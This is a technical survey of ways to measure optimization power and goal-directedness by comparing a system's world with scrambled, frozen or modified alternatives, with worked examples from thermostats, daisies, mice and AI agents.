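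An experimenter could take many such households and swap the robots' memories among them at random. Each memory and each laundry location would be as common as before, but the two would match only a quarter of the time. A robot that looks only in the room it remembers would then collect the laundry one day in four instead of every day. We can use these scrambled households as the default distribution without having to decide what a household would have done without a robot. Against that default, collecting the laundry scores −log₂(1/4), or 2 bits of optimization power.

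### Information that a system needs to survive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, use scrambling to measure how much a system's information about its environment helps it continue to exist. They divide the world into a system and an environment, and write p(x, y) for the probability that the system starts in state x and the environment in state y. The two then interact for a chosen length of time.

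Kolchinsky and Wolpert judge the result with a viability function, which measures how well the system has held together by the end. They use the negative of the system's entropy. They cite an estimate that only about one in 2^46,000,000 arrangements of a bacterium's atoms is a living bacterium. If the entropy is high, the probability is spread over so many arrangements that the bacterium is almost certainly dead. But low entropy does not guarantee survival. They point out that a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy, so this function would not register the difference if one turned into the other.

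They then replace p(x, y) with p(x)p(y), which keeps each system state and each environment state as common as before but pairs them at random. Everything afterwards follows the same laws as in the actual world. The comparison gives:

value of information = viability in the actual world − viability in the scrambled world

Swapping rocks between fields makes them no more likely to crumble within a year, so the information has almost no value for a rock. The same is true of a hurricane over an hour if the swap puts it above another stretch of warm ocean under cool air. But a bird that has hidden food in one forest is more likely to die within the year if it is swapped into another, where it can't find hidden food, so the information has high value for the bird. The value can also be negative, as it would be for a mutant bacterium that sensed food and swam away from it.

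### How much of the information matters

Scrambling all the information at once does not show which of it was useful. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a system with one bit of information about which of two places contains food and another 1,000 bits that make no difference to its survival. To separate the useful bit from the rest, they sort the environment's states into groups and scramble everything except the system's information about which group the environment is in. The amount of useful information is the smallest mutual information that leaves viability unchanged, which is 1 bit in this example.

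They tried this on a simulated agent that starts in the middle of a row of five locations, one of which contains food. The agent knows exactly where the food is, which amounts to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of information. It can eat anything in its own location or the ones on either side, so it doesn't need to distinguish between the three middle locations. Merging them leaves three groups with probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, and an entropy of 1.37 bits. About 60% of the agent's information therefore matters to its survival.

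The value of that information is much larger, at 22.1 bits, because an agent that goes too long without food enters a high-entropy state that represents death. A small amount of information can have a very large effect. In another of Kolchinsky and Wolpert's examples, a hamburger containing a million joules is in one of two places, and the system has time to visit only one. Knowing which place to visit gains the system 500,000 joules on average, whereas acquiring one bit at room temperature requires a minimum of about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

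Partial scrambling can miss information that has a backup. If a bird remembers two stores of food and needs only one, scrambling its memory of either store alone makes no difference, but scrambling both may kill it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's method handles this better than disturbing one thing at a time, because it covers every grouping of the environment's states. It shows that the bird needs one of the two memories, but not which one.

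The scrambling described so far happens once, at the start, so it would show little about a bacterium that begins with no information about where its food is and senses the direction as it swims. For such cases, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble the continuing flow of information from the environment to the system. They measure this flow by transfer entropy, the mutual information between the environment's present state and the system's next state, given the system's present state. The bacterium still takes measurements, but they no longer match the water around it. The environment responds to the bacterium as before.

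### The choices that scrambling leaves open

Kolchinsky and Wolpert state that their results depend on where the boundary lies, how long the system runs and which starting distribution the researcher uses. They do not claim there is one best way to scramble.

The bird's fate after scrambling depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If the system is the bird alone, its hidden seeds belong to the environment, and scrambling separates the bird from them. If the system includes the seeds, they move to the new forest with the bird, and it may survive. The time span matters too, since the swapped bird would be fine for the first hour. For people, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest a span somewhere between a tenth of a second, about the fastest human reaction time, and a century.

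The hurricane scores low because every environment in the starting distribution suits hurricanes. If the distribution also included winter days with cold water and no hurricane, random pairing would put some hurricanes over cold water, where they would weaken, and the value of information would rise. Filan's bottle cap has the same problem. Swapping caps among identical bottles keeps the water in as well as before, which fits Filan's view that a cap is not an optimizer, but if the bottles were of every size, most of the swapped caps would leak. A cap's size carries information about its bottle's size, and the method doesn't distinguish this kind of fit from a memory.

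Scrambling can also be fat-handed. Moving a real bird to a strange forest separates it from its mate as well as its food. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that, even in theory, scrambling a system that interacts strongly with its environment may add or remove a large amount of energy. They leave it to future work to design interventions that avoid this.

They suggest making some of these choices less subjective by looking for the boundary, time span and starting distribution that give the highest value or amount of useful information. This search might also locate agents automatically. It would be less helpful to someone who already has a particular system in mind, because a different one might score highest.

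To apply the method to humanity as a whole, we would need a distribution over many Earths so that we could pair the people of one with the forests and rivers of another. We can generate many planets in a simulation.

### A planet regulated by daisies

Andrew Watson and James Lovelock published the Daisyworld model in 1983 to show how life might keep a planet habitable without intending to. The planet has black daisies, which warm it by absorbing sunlight, and white daisies, which cool it by reflecting sunlight. Both grow best at the same temperature. When the planet's star is dim, black daisies do better and warm the planet. As the star brightens, white daisies take over and cool it, so the temperature stays within the range daisies can tolerate.

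Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank (2024), in *Exo-Daisy World*, added a star that flickers at random and a planet that takes time to warm or cool. They treated the two daisy populations as the system, and the planet's temperature and the star's brightness as the environment. Their viability function is the average share of habitable land that daisies cover. They ran the model with average brightness between 0.3 and 2.4 times the level that would suit daisies on a bare planet, and measured the mutual information between system and environment.

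Most of the simulated planets fell into two clusters, one with little mutual information and few daisies, the other with much more of both. Viability rose sharply at about 2.5 bits and again at about 3.5 bits, then levelled off. Sowinski and colleagues suggest that daisies might need 3.5 bits to establish themselves and 2.5 bits to persist. But these figures depend on how finely the researchers divided up the variables. Their divisions capped mutual information at log₂ 25, or about 4.64 bits, so the jumps came at roughly half and three-quarters of the maximum.

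A more serious limit is that Sowinski and colleagues left out the scrambling. Running every possible intervention would have taken too much computation, so they measured only correlations, and they do not claim to have found a strict threshold for survival. Some of the association between low information and low viability would also appear even if the daisies had never benefited from the information. On a planet where all the daisies have died, their number is always zero, and a variable that never changes has no mutual information with anything.

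Their study does include a clean removal, because a programmer can set both daisy populations to zero and leave the other equations unchanged. On planets where daisies were thriving, temperature usually tracked the star's brightness less closely than on the same planets without daisies. This effect of life on the planet is well defined only because the model has an equation for each kind of daisy and nothing that could grow in the daisies' place. Sowinski and colleagues call it a toy model and do not expect real planets to behave this way.

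### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

Kolchinsky and Wolpert compare two worlds to find out what information did. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on what it could have done. A controller meets an environment in state X and takes action A, after which the environment is in state Y. The rule by which the controller chooses actions is its policy. A blind policy is one whose actions carry no information about the state, so I(X; A) = 0. It may always take the same action or choose one by tossing a coin. The theorem is:

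H(X) − H(Y) ≤ best blind reduction + I(X; A)

Each bit of information about the state can therefore reduce the final entropy by at most one bit beyond what a blind policy could achieve. Touchette and Lloyd study entropy because controlling a system usually means narrowing its range of possible states. Low entropy is not enough for good control, though, since a room that always ends up in the same mess also has low entropy.

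In their simplest example, the environment is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the controller can either leave it alone or switch it. A blind controller cannot reduce the entropy below 1 bit. A controller that can see the state gains one bit of information, which lets it remove that one bit of entropy by switching every 1 to 0 and leaving every 0 alone.

The proof groups all the cases in which the controller took the same action. Within a group, the controller behaves like a blind one that always takes that action, so the entropy falls by at most the best blind reduction. Sorting the cases by action also lowers the uncertainty about the starting state by I(X; A) on average. Within the groups, entropy can therefore fall by at most the sum of these two amounts on average. Recombining the groups cannot lower the final entropy, so the same limit holds for all the cases together.

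### The five-bit guessing game

*Proof Explained* applies the theorem to a game. A computer picks one of the 32 strings of five binary digits at random, and the player enters a string of their own. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible.

A blind player can do almost nothing. If the player always guesses 11111, that string becomes 00000, so 00000 has probability 2/32 and 30 other strings have 1/32 each. The entropy falls from 5 bits to 4.94. A player who sees the first digit can copy it and guess 1 for the rest, which matches two of the 32 strings. Each further digit the player sees doubles the number of matches.

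| Digits seen | Strings matched, out of 32 | Entropy of the output in bits | Information the theorem guarantees in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.938 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.851 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.637 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.108 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.829 | 1.171 |
| 5 | 32 | 0 | 4 |

The last column shows how much information an observer could infer from the output alone. It is always less than the information the player has, except when the player has none. This is partly because the theorem allows the blind player to start from any distribution of strings, which raises the best blind reduction from the 0.06 bits achieved in this game to 1 bit. For example, if the computer picked only 00000 or 11111, with equal probability, a player who always guessed 11111 would remove the 1 bit of entropy. So when a player who sees four digits removes 2.17 bits, the observer can be sure only that the player has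 at least 1.17 bits of information.

The theorem would be false if the blind player had the same starting distribution as the sighted player, although that comparison would be more natural. Suppose that a wrong guess makes the computer output a random string other than 00000, and that the computer picks only strings ending in 1. The starting entropy is 4 bits. A player who sees the first four digits always guesses correctly and removes all 4 bits. A blind player is usually wrong and raises the entropy by at least 0.95 bits. Adding the sighted player's 4 bits of information to the blind player's −0.95 would give a limit of 3.05 bits, which is less than the 4 bits the sighted player removes.

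If the blind player can choose any starting distribution, the best blind reduction in this harsher game is zero, because they can start with a known string. The theorem then guarantees 4 bits of information, which is exactly what the player has. The theorem is most useful in environments like this one, where acting blindly makes things worse. Touchette and Lloyd give the example of a chaotic system, in which small errors grow quickly. If errors double at every step, a controller needs at least one bit of information per step to stop the uncertainty from growing.

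### Steering toward a goal

The theorem can fail to detect information even in a simple case. Suppose it rains half the time and someone has an errand to run. They can go out with an umbrella, go out without one, or stay at home. They succeed if they go out suitably equipped for the weather and fail otherwise. Someone who succeeds 99% of the time, whatever the weather, clearly knows something about the weather. The entropy falls from 1 bit for the weather to 0.08 bits for the outcome, a reduction of 0.92 bits.

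But a person who always stays at home fails every time, so the outcome has no entropy. This blind policy reduces entropy by 1 bit, more than the person who usually succeeds does. The theorem then gives a lower bound of −0.08 bits on the information, which is uninformative because mutual information is never negative. The bound is this weak because the best blind reduction takes into account every blind way of making the outcome predictable, however useless.

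A 2026 extension of the theorem replaces entropy with distance from a goal distribution, the probabilities that the outcomes ought to have. The distance, or loss, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D(G‖P) = Σ G(y) log₂ [G(y)/P(y)]

where G(y) is the goal probability of outcome y and P(y) is its actual probability. The loss of a policy is the average of this over the states of the environment. If the goal is always to succeed, the loss in each state is just −log₂ of the probability of success. The extension then gives:

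loss of the best blind policy ≤ loss of the actual policy + I(X; A) + correction

The correction is proportional to the square root of the actual policy's loss, so it disappears if the policy meets its goal perfectly.

Staying at home no longer helps, because it never succeeds and so its loss is infinite. The best blind policy is to go out and toss a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, which has a loss of 1 bit. The person who succeeds 99% of the time has a loss of about 0.01 bits, so we can use the extension to show that they must have information about the weather.

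In the same example, if the person always goes out and chooses wrongly 1% of the time, their choice has 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 bits of mutual information with the weather. But their loss is almost 0.99 bits lower than that of the best blind policy, so the inequality would be false without a correction of at least 0.07 bits.

This version has other advantages. The blind policy faces the same weather as the actual one, and there is a procedure for calculating the lowest loss it can achieve. The goal can also be a high-entropy distribution. For example, a good poker player with a fairly strong hand should sometimes raise, sometimes call and sometimes fold, because opponents can exploit a player who always does the same thing.

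If a version of the theorem for expected utility, the average of a score for each outcome, copies the original too closely, information never appears to help. No policy can improve the average score by more than the largest improvement possible from any one starting state. A blind policy that can choose its starting distribution can achieve that improvement by always starting in that state and taking the best action for it. According to *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019), Delvenne and Sandberg suggested in 2013 how to extend the theorem to more general costs.

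### Influence without information

Earplugs reduce noise without any information about it. Noise-cancelling headphones detect the incoming sound and produce an opposite wave, so scrambling the signal from their microphones would stop them from working properly. The earplugs might block more noise than the headphones, but swapping one person's earplugs for an identical pair would change nothing. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2004) gives a throttle and a handbrake as examples of devices that act the same way whatever the state of the system.

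Much of humanity's influence on the Earth is of this kind. If every coal-fired power station ran on another station's timetable, some cities would have blackouts, but the same amount of coal would produce about the same amount of carbon dioxide. Scrambling would therefore reveal little of the warming that climate scientists attribute to people. It would reveal much more of their influence on harvests, which depend on farmers planting the right crop in the right place at the right time.

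A system can also have a lot of information and make no difference with it. In the guessing game, a player who sees all five digits and enters the opposite of each one has 5 bits of mutual information with the computer's string. The guess never matches, so the output still has 5 bits of entropy. A player who can't see the digits does slightly better.

Even the blind player in that game has used some knowledge. Guessing 00000 achieves nothing, because a match leaves the output unchanged, and a player who avoids it must know the rules or have been lucky. Mutual information with the current state does not measure this knowledge of how the environment works, but Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) measure it in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*. They consider an environment with n states and m actions, and assume that all the ways it might respond are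 equally likely in advance. Observing a deterministic policy that is optimal for some goal then gives exactly n log₂ m bits of information about how the environment responds. With 10 states and 4 actions, this is 20 bits. The goal must not value every outcome equally, because then any policy would be optimal.

Scrambling also doesn't stop the rest of the world from responding. Suppose someone scrambles what Filan's Go player sees, so that the player's moves no longer depend on the board. The player starts to play badly, Shin Jinseo takes over, and the side still wins 95% of the time. The player's knowledge of the board would seem to make almost no difference to the result, just as the player seemed to make almost none when we removed them.

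## Freezing a system's response or replacing its policy

Scrambling makes a system behave differently, and the people around it may react, as Shin Jinseo did when the Go-playing system began to make bad moves. Freezing makes a system repeat what it actually did, so that it cannot respond to a change. A frozen thermostat turns the heating on and off at exactly the times it actually did, however cold the room becomes. The frozen world is identical to the real one until somebody changes something else.

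### Bostock's differential measure

J. Bostock, who writes about AI safety on the forum LessWrong, wanted to define optimization without mentioning the optimizer's absence or a "null" action, because different null actions give different answers. Bostock's method is to nudge a variable in the past and see how far a variable in the future moves, first with the agent free to respond and then with it frozen:

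score = −log₂ (sensitivity with the agent free ÷ sensitivity with the agent frozen)

Sensitivity here means how far the future variable moves per unit of nudge, when the nudge is very small.

*Briefly Extending Differential Optimization to Distributions* gives the example of an agent that pushes a quantity 80% of the way to zero. If the quantity starts at 10, the agent subtracts 8 and leaves 2. If it starts at 11, the agent subtracts 8.8 and leaves 2.2, so a nudge of 1 moves the result by 0.2. A frozen agent would still subtract 8 and leave 3, so the same nudge would move the result by 1. The score is −log₂(0.2/1) = log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. Each bit means that the agent has halved the effect of a disturbance; the score does not measure how improbable the result was.

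Thermostats are Bostock's usual example. Suppose one continuously closes the gap between a room's temperature and its target at a rate of 10% of the gap per minute. If a draught cools the room by 1 degree, the gap after ten minutes is e⁻¹, or 0.37 degrees. If the heating were frozen to its recorded schedule and no heat passed through the walls, the room would still be 1 degree colder, so the thermostat scores 1.4 bits. A thermostat twice as strong leaves a gap of 0.14 degrees and scores 2.9 bits. In general, a thermostat of strength k scores kt/ln 2 bits after time t. Doubling either the strength or the time doubles the score, so we can compare two thermostats only over the same period.

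Real walls let heat through, so any disturbance fades by itself. If the walls alone would reduce it by 5% per minute, the draught's effect after ten minutes is 0.22 degrees with the weaker thermostat free and 0.61 degrees with it frozen. The ratio is still 0.37 and the score still 1.4 bits. This measure separates the thermostat's contribution from the walls', whereas Flint's test would show only that the whole room recovers.

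A stronger thermostat does not always do better if it acts only once a minute. One that corrects 120% of a 1-degree gap overshoots by 0.2 degrees, which scores 2.3 bits if we ignore the direction. Doubling its strength to 240% makes it overshoot by 1.4 degrees, which lowers the score to −0.5 bits and makes the swings grow every minute.

A negative score means that the system amplifies the disturbance. The smithy that trades with the mine also has a negative score. A flood that directly cuts the mine's output by 1 tonne of ore a day eventually cuts it by 1.33 tonnes, because less ore means fewer tools for the mine. If the smithy stayed frozen at 2 crates, the loss would be 1 tonne, so the smithy scores −0.4 bits.

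In *Differential Optimization Reframes and Generalizes Utility-Maximization*, Bostock treats amplification as a clue to what an agent wants. Turning up a thermostat's dial warms the room if the thermostat is free to respond and does nothing if it is frozen, so the dial gets a score of minus infinity. Bostock calls such variables "utility-like" and those whose influence the agent cancels "victims". A commenter objected that what people respond to does not reveal what they want, since both teams in a football match respond to the ball but want it in different places. Bostock replied that the players cancel the ball's present position, because they force it toward the goal from wherever it is, and amplify the position of the opponent's goal. Amplification matches what the agent wants in the football and thermostat examples, but not in the smithy, which amplifies floods although nobody there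 wants to.

### What freezing leaves open

Freezing a system's response avoids much of the trouble with removing the system. The thermostat is still on the wall, we have a record of what it did, and we don't have to decide whether the owner would have bought a different one.

Someone still has to decide what to freeze. Bostock admits choosing the agent's boundary arbitrarily, and suggests starting with a large set of variables inside the agent and moving them out one at a time. If moving a variable out greatly reduces the agent's measured influence, that variable may have been an important part of the agent, though Bostock warns that this might not always be true.

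The choice matters when several controllers act on the same disturbance. Suppose a thermostat cancels 80% of a disturbance and the owner, by adjusting a window, cancels half of the rest. Freezing the thermostat gives 2.3 bits, freezing the owner gives 1 bit, and freezing both gives 3.3 bits, so the separate scores add up to the joint score. Now suppose the owner instead cancels 10% of the original disturbance, whatever the thermostat does. A tenth of the disturbance still remains, and freezing both still gives 3.3 bits. But freezing the thermostat alone gives 3.2 bits and freezing the owner alone gives 1 bit, so the separate scores add up to 4.2 bits, more than the joint score.

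A measure based on tiny nudges is also a poor guide to the effects of large changes. On a mild day, a thermostat might cancel 80% of a nudge and score 2.3 bits. On a bitter night, the heating is already at full power and can't respond to a little more cold, so the thermostat scores zero, even if the heating is all that keeps the pipes from freezing. An owner who steps in only when the room is 3 degrees too cold would also score zero on most days. Larger nudges would reveal the owner's contribution, but they make frozen behaviour stranger. For example, a farmer whose behaviour was frozen would keep driving the same tractor along the same rows after the field had flooded.

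For humanity, the measure would capture responses and miss most side effects. If a volcano added 1 part per million of carbon dioxide to the air, people would emit about as much as before, so freezing their behaviour would change almost nothing. Humanity's score for carbon dioxide would be close to zero, although people have raised its concentration by about half since 1850.

Bostock has tried to extend the measure to uncertain starting values. Suppose the quantity that the agent pushes toward zero is normally distributed, and the agent reduces its standard deviation from σ to 0.2σ. Bostock first compared this with a world in which the agent responds to an independent quantity with the same distribution, which amounts to scrambling. In that world the result has a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.8²)σ, or 1.28σ, and the score is 2.7 bits instead of 2.3. The extra 0.4 bits come from the variation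 that the misdirected actions add. Holding the agent's input at one value and averaging over the possible values restores the score of 2.3 bits. The extension does not yet cover agents with several sets of arrows running in and out of them, which seems to exclude a thermostat that keeps checking the room.

### Comparing an action with the alternatives

Another way to keep a system in place is to let it act but replace its policy. Altair's early post *mathematical measures of optimization power* asks whether "in the absence of" an optimizer means that its matter is gone, that it is present but inactive, or that it never existed. A reader suggested replacing the system's output with random noise instead. The score would then be:

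score = expected value of the chosen action − average expected value of all available actions

For an AI that affects the world only through a network cable, the available actions are all the signals it could send. For a person, they might be all the signals the brain could send down the spinal cord. The reader hoped this would separate skill from physical power, so that paralysed people would not count as less intelligent just because they could not raise an arm. A second reader proposed dividing the score by the standard deviation of the options' values, so that doubling every value would not double the score.

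The second reader also noticed that the score depends on where in the body the paralysis originates. Suppose the brain can send four signals, one of which lifts a glass of water, which is worth 1, while the others do nothing. The score is the value of the person's choice minus the average value of the four signals, so a healthy person who sends the right signal scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If the nerves in the arm are damaged, no signal lifts the glass, so the choice and the average are both worth 0 and the score is 0. If brain damage stops the person from sending the right signal, the choice is worth 0 but the average is still 0.25, so the score is −0.25. Neither patient can drink, and their scores differ only because we put the boundary of the agent at the top of the spinal cord.

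The first reader defended this by arguing that imprisoning a man reduces his freedom but not his intelligence. That justifies ignoring obstacles outside the boundary, but it does not show where the boundary should go.

Altair raised three objections to using random output as a baseline. Forest fires, natural selection and car factories have no obvious list of possible outputs. Weighting the outputs equally needs a justification. Random output can also do enormous damage, as it would in a car steered at random, whereas a car with no driver stays where it is. The reader answered that a car steered at random is dangerous only because skilled people built it to be powerful. For natural selection, the reader suggested comparing the mutations that spread through a population with a random selection of the mutations that occurred.

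The reader's answer about the car explains the damage, but random output is still not a neutral baseline. If everyone on Earth started moving at random, nobody would eat, and most people would be dead within days. The comparison world would soon resemble one where humanity had vanished, except for the damage caused by people moving at random at the controls of aircraft and power stations.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

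*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also uses random behaviour as a baseline, but its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), scores how well a goal predicts a system's choices rather than how good the results are. The measure builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour.

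Their main example is a mouse that sees a piece of cheese to its left or right, with equal probability, and goes toward it 80% of the time. The calculation begins with a guess about the mouse's goal, such as a payoff of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. For every average payoff a mouse could achieve, we then find the most random policy that achieves it. This gives a range of imaginary mice, from hopeless to perfect, about which we assume nothing except how successful they are. When there is only one decision, these policies have the form:

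probability of an action ∝ e^(β × expected payoff)

If β is zero, the imaginary mouse chooses at random. As β grows, it chooses the better action more often, and if β is negative, it prefers the worse one. The β that best predicts the real mouse's choices here is ln 2, which gives an 80% chance of going toward the cheese. MEG is the average log-probability that this policy gives to the real mouse's choices, minus the log-probability that a random guess would give them.

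In bits, the best policy's average is 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = −0.72, and the random guess gets −1, so the mouse scores 0.28 bits. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 1 bit. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which make the scores 0.19 and 0.69.)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, which MacDermott co-wrote, had not found a satisfactory measure based on payoffs. Adding a terrible outcome that could never happen changed one candidate measure, and doubling every payoff doubled another. MEG avoids the second problem because doubling the payoffs halves the best β and leaves the predictions unchanged.

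The score measures evidence that a system pursues a goal, not how much the system changes the world. A president who makes one choice between war and peace can score at most 1 bit, while a mouse that makes ten left-or-right choices can score 10. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 1 bit, because its choices could be predicted perfectly from the cheese's location. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this result can give worse-than-random performance a negative score.

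That sign would be misleading for Filan's Go player. Suppose we treat the game as a single choice between playing well, which gives the player's side a 60% chance of winning, and playing badly, which brings in Shin and raises that chance to 95%. A player who knows nothing about Shin always plays well. Under the calculation, this choice perfectly fits the goal of losing, so the signed score would be −1 bit. Keeping the player in place does not prevent this error if we judge the player's choices by consequences the player does not know about.

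MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row, while wind sometimes pushes it toward the edge. In one experiment, they mixed random moves into good policies, and the score fell toward zero as the share of random moves rose. In another, they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges. The best policy's score for the stated goal fell, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence of trying.

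In the second experiment, a small neural network searched for the goal that best explained the agent's behaviour. The score stayed high as the target grew, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour looked as if those squares were its only goal. These checks are reassuring, but they were run in a tiny world, and the second also shows that the best-fitting goal need not be the one the agent was pursuing.

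MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends heavily on which variables they consider. Any system that always makes the same choice in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed toward its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would be uninformative. If researchers leave out the variable that a system optimizes, its score may be much too low. The calculation also requires running different policies in the system's environment, which we can do in a simulated grid but not on the Earth.

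### Disputes over the goal

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such scores only measure how well a formal model fits a system, so goal-directedness cannot be an objective quantity. They imagine a maze with no cheese, where every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse searching for it looks the same as one wandering at random. MEG gives both mice a score of zero. They argue that zero is also the highest score possible in that maze, so it doesn't show that either mouse lacks the goal. If we interpret MEG as a measure of evidence, however, zero is the right score, because nothing a mouse did in that maze could show whether it wanted cheese.

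Their objection about how to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want just to win, or to win by a certain margin. More experiments could distinguish some of these possibilities, but a researcher has to think of each one before testing it.

Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that compete for the same cheese and watch each other. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best policy depends on the other's, and the methods they discuss for solving such problems soon become too slow as the number of decisions grows. They suggest simulating how goal-directed behaviour emerges from interactions instead of assuming that a goal inside each agent causes it. Their objection matters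 for humanity because most human decisions depend on what other people are likely to do.

A low score can also reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of effort. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, separates the two by comparing an AI system's performance with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities. Random performance scores 0 and full use scores 1. Suppose that stacking blocks at random produces a 10-centimetre tower, and separate tests of the system's abilities imply that it could build a 30-centimetre one. If it builds a 25-centimetre tower, it scores 0.75, because 25 is three-quarters of the way from 10 to 30. A system that measures blocks badly can therefore score 1 without building the best possible tower. A score above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated the system's abilities.

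### Would the system adapt?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would switch to a different policy if its actions had different consequences. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, even though it is as effective as a well-designed valve, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

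They illustrate this with a mouse on ice. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it tries to go left. If the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change will try to go left. A mouse that still tried to go right would fail the test, no matter how often it had got the cheese before.

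Kenton and colleagues do almost the opposite of freezing. They ensure that the agent can learn about a change before it chooses a policy, whereas Bostock prevents the agent from responding to the change.

The test can also distinguish an end from a means. Suppose the experimenter delivers the cheese at random, wherever the mouse goes. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into a procedure that changes one part of the system at a time, holds the others fixed, and records which policies change. They prove that the procedure correctly identifies the agents and their goals under certain assumptions. Few real experiments could meet the assumption that every agent responds in the best possible way to every change, or the assumption that the experimenter can make any variable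 depend on its causes in any way she likes.

A thermostat fails the test if we consider it alone. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, making the room colder. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Once training ends, the system usually cannot adapt to a change in what its actions do, but retraining it after the change would produce a different policy. By this reasoning, Filan's bottle cap would also be part of an agent if we included its designers.

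The answer also depends on which variables the researcher includes. If the cheese is left out, the procedure identifies the mouse's position as its goal. If a person and a robot share the same goal, the procedure treats them as a single agent. MacDermott and colleagues add that the procedure gives only a yes or no, whereas MEG gives a number. But they suggest that it might help MEG distinguish a system's real goal from one that merely fits its behaviour in familiar conditions, since the real goal should still predict its behaviour when conditions change.

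The adaptation test separates people's directed influence from their side effects. If fertilizer stopped making wheat grow, farmers would soon stop spreading it. If burning coal stopped warming the planet, power stations would probably burn at least as much as they do now. The test would therefore classify larger harvests as something farmers aim for, and a warmer planet as a side effect of making electricity. It would not measure the size of either effect.

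### Learning about the world from how an agent adapts

An agent that adapts well must have some knowledge of how the world works, and an observer can recover part of that knowledge from the agent's choices. Suppose a doctor has two treatments, one that works only for patients with a certain disease and one that works only for patients without it. The doctor prescribes the first when the chance of disease is above a half. An experimenter who does not know how common the disease is gives the disease to a growing share of patients, chosen at random, and tells the doctor the share each time. If the doctor switches treatments when the share reaches 37.5%, the disease must originally have affected 20% of patients, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5.

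*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, extends this idea to whole causal graphs. In their simulations, they changed hidden diseases, recorded how a doctor's choices changed, and used these records to estimate how common the diseases were and which one caused the other. They could usually identify the causal structure even when the doctor made fairly serious mistakes. *Math for AI safety* (2026) states the general theorem. In almost all the models it covers, an agent that responds perfectly to every local intervention reveals the exact causal graph and probabilities of everything that bears on its goal. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is only approximately right.

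In principle, such a model could supply some of the equations we would need to predict a world without the agent. But the observer must know the agent's goal and see how the agent responds to a very wide range of interventions, and no one can run that experiment on humanity. The recovered model also leaves out whatever does not matter to the agent, just as we couldn't learn from even a perfect doctor's prescriptions whether the hospital roof leaks.

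## Small, random and explicitly listed interventions

To study how the length of an operation affects patients, a hospital can ask what would happen if surgeons took 15 minutes off every lung cancer operation that lasts more than an hour and left the others alone. *Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies* (2023) gives this example of asking about a small change instead of complete removal. Unlike a world without surgery, the imagined hospital is almost the same as the real one, so researchers can learn a good deal about it from the records of real patients.

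### Shifting everyone a little

A modified treatment policy is a rule that starts from the exposure each person or place actually has and assigns a new one. If the actual exposure is a, the new exposure d(a) might be a − 15 or 0.9a. The effect of the policy is the average, over everyone in the study, of

outcome under d(a) − outcome under a

Balkus, Delaney and Hejazi (2024), in *The causal effects of modified treatment policies under network interference*, note that researchers can estimate such an effect even where giving everyone the same exposure would be impossible or senseless. For example, nobody could give a village beside a motorway the air of a mountain village, but its air could be 10% cleaner, and similar villages may already have air that clean.

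Each year, a policy that lasts several years modifies the exposure that would have arisen given the policy's effects so far. Suppose a farmer uses 100 litres of pesticide a year and the policy cuts her use by 10%, to 90 litres. If the cut lets pests multiply, she might want 110 litres the next year, and the policy would reduce this to 99. This definition lets the farmer and the pests respond, whereas freezing would hold her to her original schedule. *Modified treatment policies that depend on the sequence of natural treatment values* (2026) extends the method to rules that also depend on what she would have chosen in earlier years.

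"10% less pesticide" is still ambiguous if she uses two kinds. *Everything all at once* (2025) explains that a policy can shift each component of a mixture by a different amount and leave some unchanged, so a researcher can specify 10% less of one pesticide and the same amount of the other.

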